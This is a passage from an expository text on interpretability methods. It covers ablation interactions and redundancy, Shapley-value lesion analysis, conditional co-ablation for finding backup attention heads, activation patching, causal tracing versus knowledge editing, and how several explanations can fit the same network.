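|---|---|---|---|---|
| each supplies half the output | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| the output needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A overcomes opposition from B | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A positive interaction suggests that the parts are redundant. A negative one often means that they cooperate, so that once A has gone, B has nothing left to add. We would expect this between the name movers and the earlier heads that steer them, since steering is useless when there is nothing to steer. But opposition also gives a negative interaction, as the last row shows. To tell the two apart, we have to check whether the second removal leaves the damage as it was or undoes it. (If we apply the formula to performance instead of loss, all the signs flip.)

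For the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72 logits, more than the two separate losses combined.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure the output. In the earlier example, two neurons each sent 8 to a third, which subtracted 4 and passed the result through an S-shaped curve. After the curve, removing one neuron lowers the output by 0.02 and removing both lowers it by 0.98, so the two look almost perfectly redundant. Before the curve, the total falls from 12 to 4 and then to −4, so each removal lowers it by 8 and the interaction is zero. Both results are correct, because the redundancy comes from the curve. Similarly, an interaction in accuracy may mean only that the first ablation brought the model close to a threshold and the second took it past.

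Removing parts in pairs may not be enough either. If any one of three duplicates can supply the output, removing one or two has no effect, so every pair has an interaction of zero. The loss appears only when all three are removed. This is a third-order interaction, meaning a loss that the effects of single parts and pairs don't account for.

### The number of combinations

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and 2¹⁴⁴ subsets of any size. Gong and colleagues scanned all 144 heads one at a time, on 48 prompts, in 2.9 seconds. At that speed, scanning all the pairs would take about three and a half minutes and all the triples less than three hours, but all the subsets would take about 10³⁴ years. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and runs more slowly, so its pairs alone would take about a day.

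A researcher who can't test every combination can either sample them and average the results, or use prior knowledge to choose a few.

### Averaging over lesions

Work on the first approach began in neuroscience. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin introduced an algorithm that uses the results of a small set of lesions to predict how the system will perform after other combinations of lesions. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues concluded in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003) that localizing function requires lesions at several sites, even in simple neuronal systems. In *Causal localization of neural function* (2004), Keinan, Hilgetag and colleagues replaced the algorithm with one based on the Shapley value, which economists use to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members.

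*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* sets out the correspondence. The parts are the players, and *v*(*S*) is the system's performance when only the parts in *S* are intact. Imagine starting with every part removed and restoring them one at a time in some order *π*. Each part is credited with the improvement when it returns, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all *n*! orders:

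$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of parts that come back before part *i*.

When either of two parts is enough for full performance, whichever is restored first raises performance from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each part contributes ½, which is its Shapley value, whereas single lesions score both at 0. If performance is zero with everything removed, the Shapley values always add up to the performance of the intact system, so redundant parts can't all score 0.

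Now suppose the output needs both parts. Whichever returns first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so the average is again ½ each. Two parts that each supply half the output also get ½. The Shapley value therefore can't distinguish the first three rows of the table, although they describe quite different systems. It also gives ½ to a dormant backup that contributes nothing in the intact system, because the backup would be enough on its own, so a high Shapley value doesn't establish a contribution claim. Keinan, Kaufman and colleagues (2004), in *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis*, calculate interactions as well as contributions, and anyone using the method to locate a function should report both.

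In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared single lesions with Shapley values in a small network they had evolved to play Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. When they silenced one neuron at a time, two of the input neurons mattered most and a neuron labelled 0 hardly mattered. When they cut one connection at a time, cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did the most damage.

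Removing neuron 0 did little harm, even though it removed the self-connection along with the neuron's ten other connections. So the other connections must have been harmful once the self-connection was gone. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the network's most important contributions to connections through which two neurons inhibit themselves and each other. Without its self-inhibition, neuron 0 was presumably sending signals that made the network play badly, and removing the whole neuron stopped them.

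To estimate Shapley values, they sampled 1,000 removal orders. Neuron 0 now ranked first, and they traced its importance to the same self-connection. They concluded that single lesions give biased results. That is too strong if the question is whether the network depends on neuron 0, because it plays about as well without it. But the lesions of the neuron and of its self-connection do show that a neuron can look idle when one of its connections is vital, and this holds whether or not we accept the Shapley value as the standard.

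The average is harder to interpret in a language model. Each head is equally likely to be restored at any point in the order, so with 144 heads, only one comparison in 144 involves the otherwise intact model. In half of the comparisons, at least 72 of the other heads are missing. A Shapley value would therefore mostly describe what the head does in a badly damaged model that may hardly produce sentences.

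Neurologists can't choose where their patients' lesions fall. *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention* applies the method to stroke patients who ignore one side of space. It divides the brain into 11 bundles of fibres and counts everything else as one more part, which already allows 4,096 combinations of damage. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* divides the brain into 150 areas and a remainder. No group of patients could cover more than a tiny fraction of those combinations, so the scores depend on how well the method estimates the rest.

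### A second lesion that restores behaviour

The last row of the table has a famous example in the brain. Sprague's cats partially recovered after he removed the superior colliculus opposite their cortical lesion, which is now called the Sprague effect. *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* recounts that cutting the fibres connecting the two colliculi also produced the effect. Since this second operation leaves both colliculi in place, it suggests, as Sprague proposed, that the cats had been ignoring objects because of signals passing from one colliculus to the other.

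According to *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia*, a cortical lesion like the first also impairs intact visual circuits on the same side, including the colliculus that the cat needs to turn towards the object. *Seeing without a Scene* adds that each hemisphere normally inhibits the other, so damage to one leaves the other freer to suppress it further. In a possible human parallel, *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* describes an adult with a midbrain tumour whose neglect of the left visual field disappeared after further damage to the colliculus opposite the first lesion. One patient is weak evidence, since neglect can also improve for other reasons.

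The recovery in the Sprague effect shows that the cat can orient without the missing cortex, which counts against the idea that orienting depends on that cortex alone. But the cortex may still have been doing something essential in the intact cat by supporting one colliculus against the other. The effect therefore doesn't imply that the cortex's contribution was redundant, though Fakhar and Hilgetag take it as a sign that it was.

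A different pair of lesions in the same system has the opposite interaction. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes experiments by Mohler and Wurtz in which animals with damage to the colliculus alone could still detect spots of light. Animals that had lost part of the primary visual cortex at first couldn't detect spots in the affected part of the visual field, but could again after a month or two. Animals with both lesions were completely blind wherever the affected areas overlapped. So one colliculus can compensate for the missing cortex, while the other interferes. The positive interaction appears only after recovery, because the cortical lesion alone abolishes detection immediately after the operation, leaving little for the second lesion to add.

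### Conditional co-ablation

When we already know which parts normally do the job, we can remove them and see what becomes important. Gong and colleagues turned this into a procedure called conditional co-ablation. On the name task it works like this:

1. Choose a primary set, here the three name movers.
2. In the intact model, ablate each of the other 141 heads alone and measure how much the output changes.
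3. Ablate the name movers, then ablate each of the 141 heads as well, and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the first change from the second and rank the heads by the result.

If *u* is a head and *S* the primary set, the score is

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u\mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(\delta) = \text{average of } \sum_t p_t\,(\delta_t - \bar\delta)^2$$

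where $\delta_t$ is the change in the logit of token *t*, $p_t$ is the token's probability in the intact model, and $\bar\delta$ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. The measure ignores any shift that affects all logits equally, gives more weight to likely tokens, and doesn't require anyone to specify the right answer.

The subtraction matters because a head with a large effect in step 3 may have an equally large effect in step 2. A dormant backup has little effect in step 2 and a large one in step 3. This increase distinguishes it from an irrelevant part, whose effect stays at zero, even when the two match on all the intact-model measurements covered by Gong and colleagues' proof.

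Gong and colleagues also prove that the change in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with the primary set, of every order. With three duplicates, for example, removing two raises the effect of the third from 0 to 1. This change is the third-order interaction that testing pairs didn't reveal. The method computes the sum from 283 runs over the prompts, without measuring each interaction separately. It can't show which member of the primary set a head replaces, and interactions of opposite sign may cancel.

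### How well it finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues scored each method by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head of any other kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Pairing each of the 8 known backups with each of the 133 other candidates gives 1,064 pairs, so an AUC of 0.941 means the method ranked about 1,001 of them in the right order.

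| How the heads are ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| best gradient-based estimate from the intact model | 0.665 |
| effect of ablating each head once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| growth in that effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

AUC can overstate how well a method performs when there are few targets. Only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups, and six of the top twenty or so. That is still far better than a random ranking, which would put about one backup in the top twenty.

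The ranking depends on removing the name movers first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they moved the output. When they removed these instead, the average AUCs were 0.397 and 0.405 on two new sets of prompts. Comparable damage therefore isn't enough to make the backups important. The final normalization doesn't explain the ranking either, since the AUC rose to 0.983 when they held normalization fixed throughout the model.

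A more serious worry is circularity, because Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by checking which heads responded when they removed the name movers. Another method that compares the model before and after that removal should agree with their list. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing anything. It contained five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation identified these heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. Three of the five were also on the original list, so the check is only partly independent.

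Backups can also be detected in the intact model. Heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the name movers are often backups, and ranking heads by this measure gives an AUC of 0.93. Ranking them by attention to the right name gives 0.96. The proof doesn't cover either measure. Both do well partly because of depth, since all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers, their AUCs fall to 0.78 and 0.79, while that of conditional co-ablation stays at 0.91.

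Finding heads that resemble the backups is easier than finding a set whose removal has the same effect. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with the method's top eight heads, then compared the result with removing the name movers and the eight known backups. The margins between the two names differed by 0.99 on average, a large difference given that the intact margin is 2.57. When they removed eight random heads instead of the method's eight, the difference was 1.24. They describe the match as close, and it is closer when measured by the probabilities over all tokens, but on the margin the method's heads match the backups only modestly better than random heads do.

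### Other mechanisms and models

There is no agreed list of backups for other models, so Gong and colleagues needed another standard. For four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, they removed a primary set and then froze each remaining head at the output it gave in the intact model. If freezing a head made the behaviour worse, that head had been repairing it. The method's ranking correlated positively with this measure in eleven of twelve combinations of heads and prompts. But the average correlation was only 0.12, so the score would be a poor guide to how much repair any particular head does.

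They also tested eight models from six other families, with up to eight billion parameters. The primary set was the four strongest induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the current token's earlier occurrence and copying the token that followed it. They then used each method to choose ten more heads to remove. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, 6.7 times as much on average across families. Excluding Qwen2.5-7B lowers that average to about 3.6.

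This is weaker evidence for backups than it seems, because the test measures the total damage from removing the primary set and the chosen heads. A head that was important all along counts as much as one that became important later. The best gradient-based estimate from the intact model, which did poorly on the name task, averaged slightly higher here, at 6.9. The experiment shows that the method finds important heads in other models, but we can't tell how many are backups.

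### Choosing the first set and controlling for damage

Conditional co-ablation produces a ranking whatever primary set it starts from, so a mistaken choice of set may go unnoticed. The set need not be complete, since one correct name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94. However, adding four unrelated heads to the correct three reduced the AUC to 0.74. Someone whose first ablation changed nothing may not know where to start, because ablating a well-protected main part alone has as little visible effect as ablating its backup. Direct effects, which were large for the name movers, can suggest a starting point.

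Larger lesions also disrupt the model more. If each of two replacements pushes a later layer slightly outside its normal range, the pair may push it far enough to fail, which would look like redundancy. But when Gong and colleagues removed the same number of random heads, the effects were roughly additive, unlike those of the name movers and backups. On unrelated text, removing all eleven name movers and backups also changed the model's predictions less than removing the name movers and eight random heads, with a KL divergence of 0.09 against 0.24. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the interaction on the name task.

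### The difficulty of an exact search

A cleverer algorithm may not remove the need for prior knowledge. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that it is NP-complete to find a set of at most *u* neurons whose removal changes a network's output on a given input. We can check a proposed set quickly by ablating it, but no known algorithm can find one in every network without the running time growing explosively with the network's size. Finding a set that is only nearly as small as possible is also hard.

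Confirming redundancy is hard for a different reason. Suppose we want to know whether a behaviour survives no matter which *k* neurons we remove from a suspect set. One damaging combination refutes the claim, but confirming it may require ruling out every combination. An exclusivity claim is at least as demanding, because it requires that no circuit without the part can produce the behaviour. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) uses the term "vital set" for a set of neurons that overlaps with every circuit capable of the behaviour, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small vital set is also intractable.

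Some weaker questions can be answered quickly. For example, an algorithm can find a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it, but the rest of the circuit may include any number of unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think this is roughly what ACDC finds, which would explain why its circuits are often useful but seldom minimal.

Adolfi and colleagues proved these worst-case results for multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the parts. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it. The results also don't rule out testing a short list thoroughly, because the computation needed to check for redundancy grows steeply only with the number of candidate parts. The three name movers and eight backups have 2,048 subsets, and at the speed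 Gong and colleagues recorded, a researcher could ablate all of these subsets in under a minute.

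## Adding evidence that ablation cannot supply

Testing all 2,048 subsets would show which combinations of these eleven heads the name task depends on. It wouldn't show what any head does, because each test only removes something. Biologists also stimulate a part and record from it while the system is working. Carl Craver built these practices into an account of how researchers can establish that a part belongs to a mechanism.

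### Craver's three experiments

When someone touches the worm *C. elegans* on the head, it backs away. To find out whether a touch-sensing neuron called ALML belongs to the mechanism, a biologist can do three experiments:

1. Interfere with the part and watch the whole. Silence ALML, touch the head, and see whether the worm still backs away.
2. Stimulate the part and watch the whole. Pass current into ALML without touching the worm, and see whether it backs away.
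3. Engage the whole and watch the part. Touch the head and record whether ALML fires as the worm backs away.

In 2007 Craver proposed that a part is relevant to what the whole does if changing the part changes the whole's behaviour and changing the whole's behaviour changes the part. He called this mutual manipulability.

The main objection concerns the second half of that condition. Craver relied on James Woodward's theory of causation, in which we show that X affects Y by changing X in a way that can affect Y only through X. Baumgartner and Gebharter argued in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that Craver's account doesn't fit this theory. The worm's retreat consists of neurons firing and muscles contracting, so any intervention that changes the retreat also changes some of those parts directly. Similarly, you can't lengthen a song without lengthening some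 part of it, but the longer song doesn't cause the part to be longer.

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, accept that wholes don't cause changes in their own parts, but reply that the third experiment never required this. The biologist touches the head, which is the input to the process, and the worm's movement is the output. The three experiments therefore test ordinary causal links between an input, a part and an output. Together they show that the part lies causally between the other two. (*Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* mentions another reply, which divides the behaviour into phases and treats each as a separate variable.)

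The revised account adds a matching condition, which requires researchers to produce or block activity of the same kind, and in the same range, as the activity they record. For example, brushing the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill ALML, but it doesn't follow that brushing the head can kill it.

Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that the reply removes the incoherence only by turning the relation between a part and its mechanism into ordinary causal mediation. This matters more to philosophers who wanted a distinct, non-causal kind of explanation than to researchers trying to localize a function. Showing that a part carries influence from the input to the output gives those researchers much of what they were looking for.

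A more practical problem is that a part can pass all three experiments without carrying any such influence. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, construct a circuit in which this happens because the conditions differ from one experiment to the next. We can adapt it to an attention head with another route running beside it, which the input always activates:

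| Kind of text | When the head is active | What the output needs | Experiment the head passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | the head and the other route | ablating the head stops the output |
| 2 | only if we activate it | the head alone | activating the head produces the output |
| 3 | when the input is present | the other route alone | the input activates the head |

The input does not affect the output through the head in any of the three kinds of text, but a researcher who pooled them could easily conclude that it does. Doing every experiment on the same text, and recording the head both with and without the input, avoids this mistake. Baumgartner and Casini also recommend holding the other route at its original value, changing the input, and checking whether the output still changes.

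Craver and colleagues treat their experiments as sufficient evidence that a part belongs to a mechanism, so a part that fails one may still belong. Removing one kidney hardly changes the blood's concentration because the other kidney compensates, as backup heads do. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, fails different experiments. Removing it stops the bicycle, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and adjusting the bracket can't drive the bicycle. The bracket resembles the head that always writes about 10. Craver and colleagues count the bracket as a component, but Baumgartner and Casini reply that a standing condition like this isn't causally between the pedalling and the movement.

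### Activation patching

Two of these experiments have obvious equivalents in a network. Ablation interferes with a part, and recording a head's attention and output during the task watches the part while the whole is engaged. The closest equivalent of stimulation is activation patching, which inserts a part's output from one run into another run that lacks the relevant information:

1. Run the model on a normal input and save the part's output.
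2. Run it on a corrupted input, such as the sentence about the drink with "Mary" as the giver.
3. Run the corrupted input again, but replace the part's output with the saved one.
4. Calculate how much of the normal result returns.

With *y* for the model's output, the score in step 4 is

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}{y_{\text{normal}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

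Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3.5 on the normal sentence and −3.5 on the corrupted one, a gap of 7. If inserting one head's output raises the difference from −3.5 to −1.4, it restores 2.1 / 7, or 30%, of the gap.

Patching inserts a value that the part produced on a real input, so it meets the matching condition better than multiplying a head's output by ten would. But as with resample ablation, that value may combine with the other parts' outputs in a way that is new to the model.

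### When patching and ablation disagree

In the simplest disagreement, a gate has two inputs, A and B, which are both 1 in the normal run and both 0 in the corrupted run.

| Gate | Set A to 0 in the normal run | Set A to 1 in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| OR | output stays at 1, nothing lost | output rises from 0 to 1, all restored |
| AND | output falls from 1 to 0, all lost | output stays at 0, nothing restored |

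Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on A, while patching tests whether restoring A's normal value is enough to bring the behaviour back when everything else is corrupted. As before, ablation misses A in the OR gate, and patching misses it in the AND gate, where A can do nothing without B.

If restoring a component's activity is enough to restore the output, that is some evidence that the component normally contributes, but it isn't proof. In Gong and colleagues' construction, a backup can be active in the intact system without affecting the output. If the corrupted input switches off both the main part and the backup, inserting the backup's normal activity fully restores the output, even though the backup contributed nothing in the intact system. Also measuring the backup's direct effect in the intact run, which is zero, would prevent the mistake of counting it as a contributor.

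A trained model shows a similar disagreement. In their study of the transformer that predicts values in tables, Gupta and colleagues patched and ablated the three heads in each layer. On data following the rule *a* × *b* + *c*, these were the largest effects for each head number, in standard deviations:

| Head number | Largest patching effect | Largest ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.228 (layer 13) | 0.015 (layer 13) |
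| 1 | 0.196 (layer 12) | 0.016 (layer 12) |
| 2 | 0.228 (layer 6) | 0.076 (layer 0) |

Patching makes the three look about equally important, while ablation makes number 2 stand out. Heads in different layers are separate parts even if they share a number, so when Gupta and colleagues describe number 2 as most necessary in layer 0 and most restorable in layer 6, they are describing two different heads. A plainer reading is that the model depends on the head in layer 0, while the head in layer 6 carries information that can move the corrupted output but that the model can largely do without. Redundancy would explain the layer 6 result, though Gupta and colleagues didn't test for it by ablating heads together.

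Recording alone would have been a poor guide to which heads mattered. The attention of heads 0 and 2 in layer 0 was equally concentrated on a few places, but ablating head 0 had almost no effect. Patching also had failures on the second dataset, where the target was the square of a sum. Inserting the normal output of one head in layer 17 moved the prediction away from the normal result by 25.5% of the gap between the two runs.

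### What "stored here" can mean

Patching became popular partly as a way to find where language models store facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a version called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the normal outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one word and measures how much of the probability returns. On average, restoring early to middle layers recovered the most. Meng and colleagues therefore designed their editing method, ROME, to rewrite the weights of one such layer, and it worked well at replacing facts with false ones.

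In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the two results agreed for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, edited each one at several layers, and measured how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

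One weakness is that ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

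They explain that an earlier or later layer can override what another layer contributes. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle", and a researcher edits layer 9 so that it adds 6 to the logit of "Rome". The model now answers "Rome", although layer 9 contained nothing about the Space Needle before the edit.

"The fact is stored in layer 5" could therefore mean that the model's activity at layer 5 contains the information, that changing layer 5 is a good way to change the answer, or that layer 5's weights supply the information. Causal tracing provides evidence about where the information is present, and editing about where a change takes effect. To show that a layer's weights supply the information, a researcher would also need evidence that the information first appears in that layer's output.

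Later work suggests that successful edits are even weaker evidence of location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, retested an earlier claim that 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads encode truthfulness. With the original editing method, which adds a fixed vector to each head's output, changing these heads worked far better than changing 16 random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set, and the random heads often did just as well. They also tried 24 heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone made the model's answers about as truthful and informative as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. A trained edit can add whatever the head lacked, so its success is weak evidence of what the head did before. The study covers only one model and one set of questions, but it shows that edits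 need random controls as much as ablations do, and that the controls should get equally good edits.

Tracing can still be useful for editing. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the last word of the subject, and edits worked best at that word and in a broadly similar range of layers. The ranges didn't match exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying them. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better edits at the layers and words with larger tracing effects. Both comparisons use averages, which can agree even if tracing doesn't help predict the best layer for a particular fact.

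For particular facts, the layer that tracing identifies may not be stable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. These are only a few examples, but a fact's location in the weights can't depend on how a question is worded. Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026), for example, selects a range of layers for each model from that model's average tracing effects.

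### Several explanations that fit

Even with all the data they want, researchers may not be able to narrow the possibilities to a single mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this by searching for explanations in two ways, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

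They listed the network's subcircuits and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. To test a match, they ran the algorithm on one input but replaced the value of a step with its value from another input, then made the matching change in the network. Interchange accuracy is the proportion of these swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same answer. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that scored 100%, including some for each algorithm.

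An even smaller network shows how two explanations can both pass. Let *a* and *b* be the inputs, and let

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ a + b - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The network answers 1 if *y* is above ½.

| *a*, *b* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

We could read *h*₁ as OR, with both 1 and 2 meaning "at least one input is 1", or as the number of inputs that are 1. Swapping *h*₁ between any two runs gives the answer that both readings predict. For example, inserting the 2 from the last row into the run on (1, 0) makes *y* equal to 2, so the answer remains 1.

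The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A language model is far larger and trained on far more tasks, so we can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

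The figure of 45,543 exaggerates the problem for localization. Running a subcircuit alone shows that it could compute XOR, but not that the intact network uses it to do so, and the readings didn't have to pass any interventions. The 159 matches are more worrying because they had to pass interventions.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatist can accept many explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps us control it. Someone who wants a single explanation can demand more of it, such as accounting for all of the network's internal states or showing that whatever it leaves out has no effect. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also suggest testing each explanation against several criteria, and admit that some choices may remain open, as with two formulations of classical mechanics that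 make the same predictions.

The pragmatic reply is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict or steer a model, but it doesn't help someone who claims that a computation happens in one place. Two explanations can predict the model's behavior equally well and still locate the computation in different neurons.

### Testing an operation claim

As with the models of Gregory's radio, we need tests for which rival accounts of an operation predict different results. In a network, these tests can use new inputs or new intermediate values. Researchers should write down what each account predicts before they run the intervention, because otherwise it is too easy to adjust the description of the operation to fit the result.

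For head 9.9, we can make predictions for the sentence about the drink, in which the head normally attends to "Mary":

| Intervention | It copies the name it attends to | It copies any word it attends to | It promotes the name that occurs once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force its attention onto "John" | "John" rises | "John" rises | "Mary" rises |
| Split its attention equally between the names | both rise, by about half as much | both rise, by about half as much | only "Mary" rises |
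| Force its attention onto "store" | neither name rises | "store" rises | "Mary" rises |

These predictions are about what the head itself writes, so we should measure its direct effect as well as the final logits. If the head begins to write "John", later copy-suppression heads may lower that name's logit again, and the final logits could fail to show that the prediction was correct. The matching condition also requires us to keep the attention we impose within the range the head shows on ordinary sentences.

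New inputs should differ from the sentences that suggested the claim. We could use names outside Wang and colleagues' list of 100, sentences with three people, and text that isn't about giving. If the head copies common names but not rare ones, we have to narrow the claim to common names, however well it held on the original sentences.

Predicting the size of a change is a stronger test than predicting which answer the network will give. In the small XOR network, reading *h*₁ as OR and reading it as a count give the same predicted answers after every swap. But raising *h*₁ from 1 to 2 with *h*₂ held at 0 should leave *y* unchanged if *h*₁ represents OR, and should double it if *h*₁ represents a count. In fact, *y* doubles. OR is still a usable summary for predicting the network's yes-or-no answers, but it is wrong as an account of how the network computes *y*.

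The right explanation may be one nobody has proposed yet, so it makes sense to ask someone who doubts the claim to choose the next intervention.
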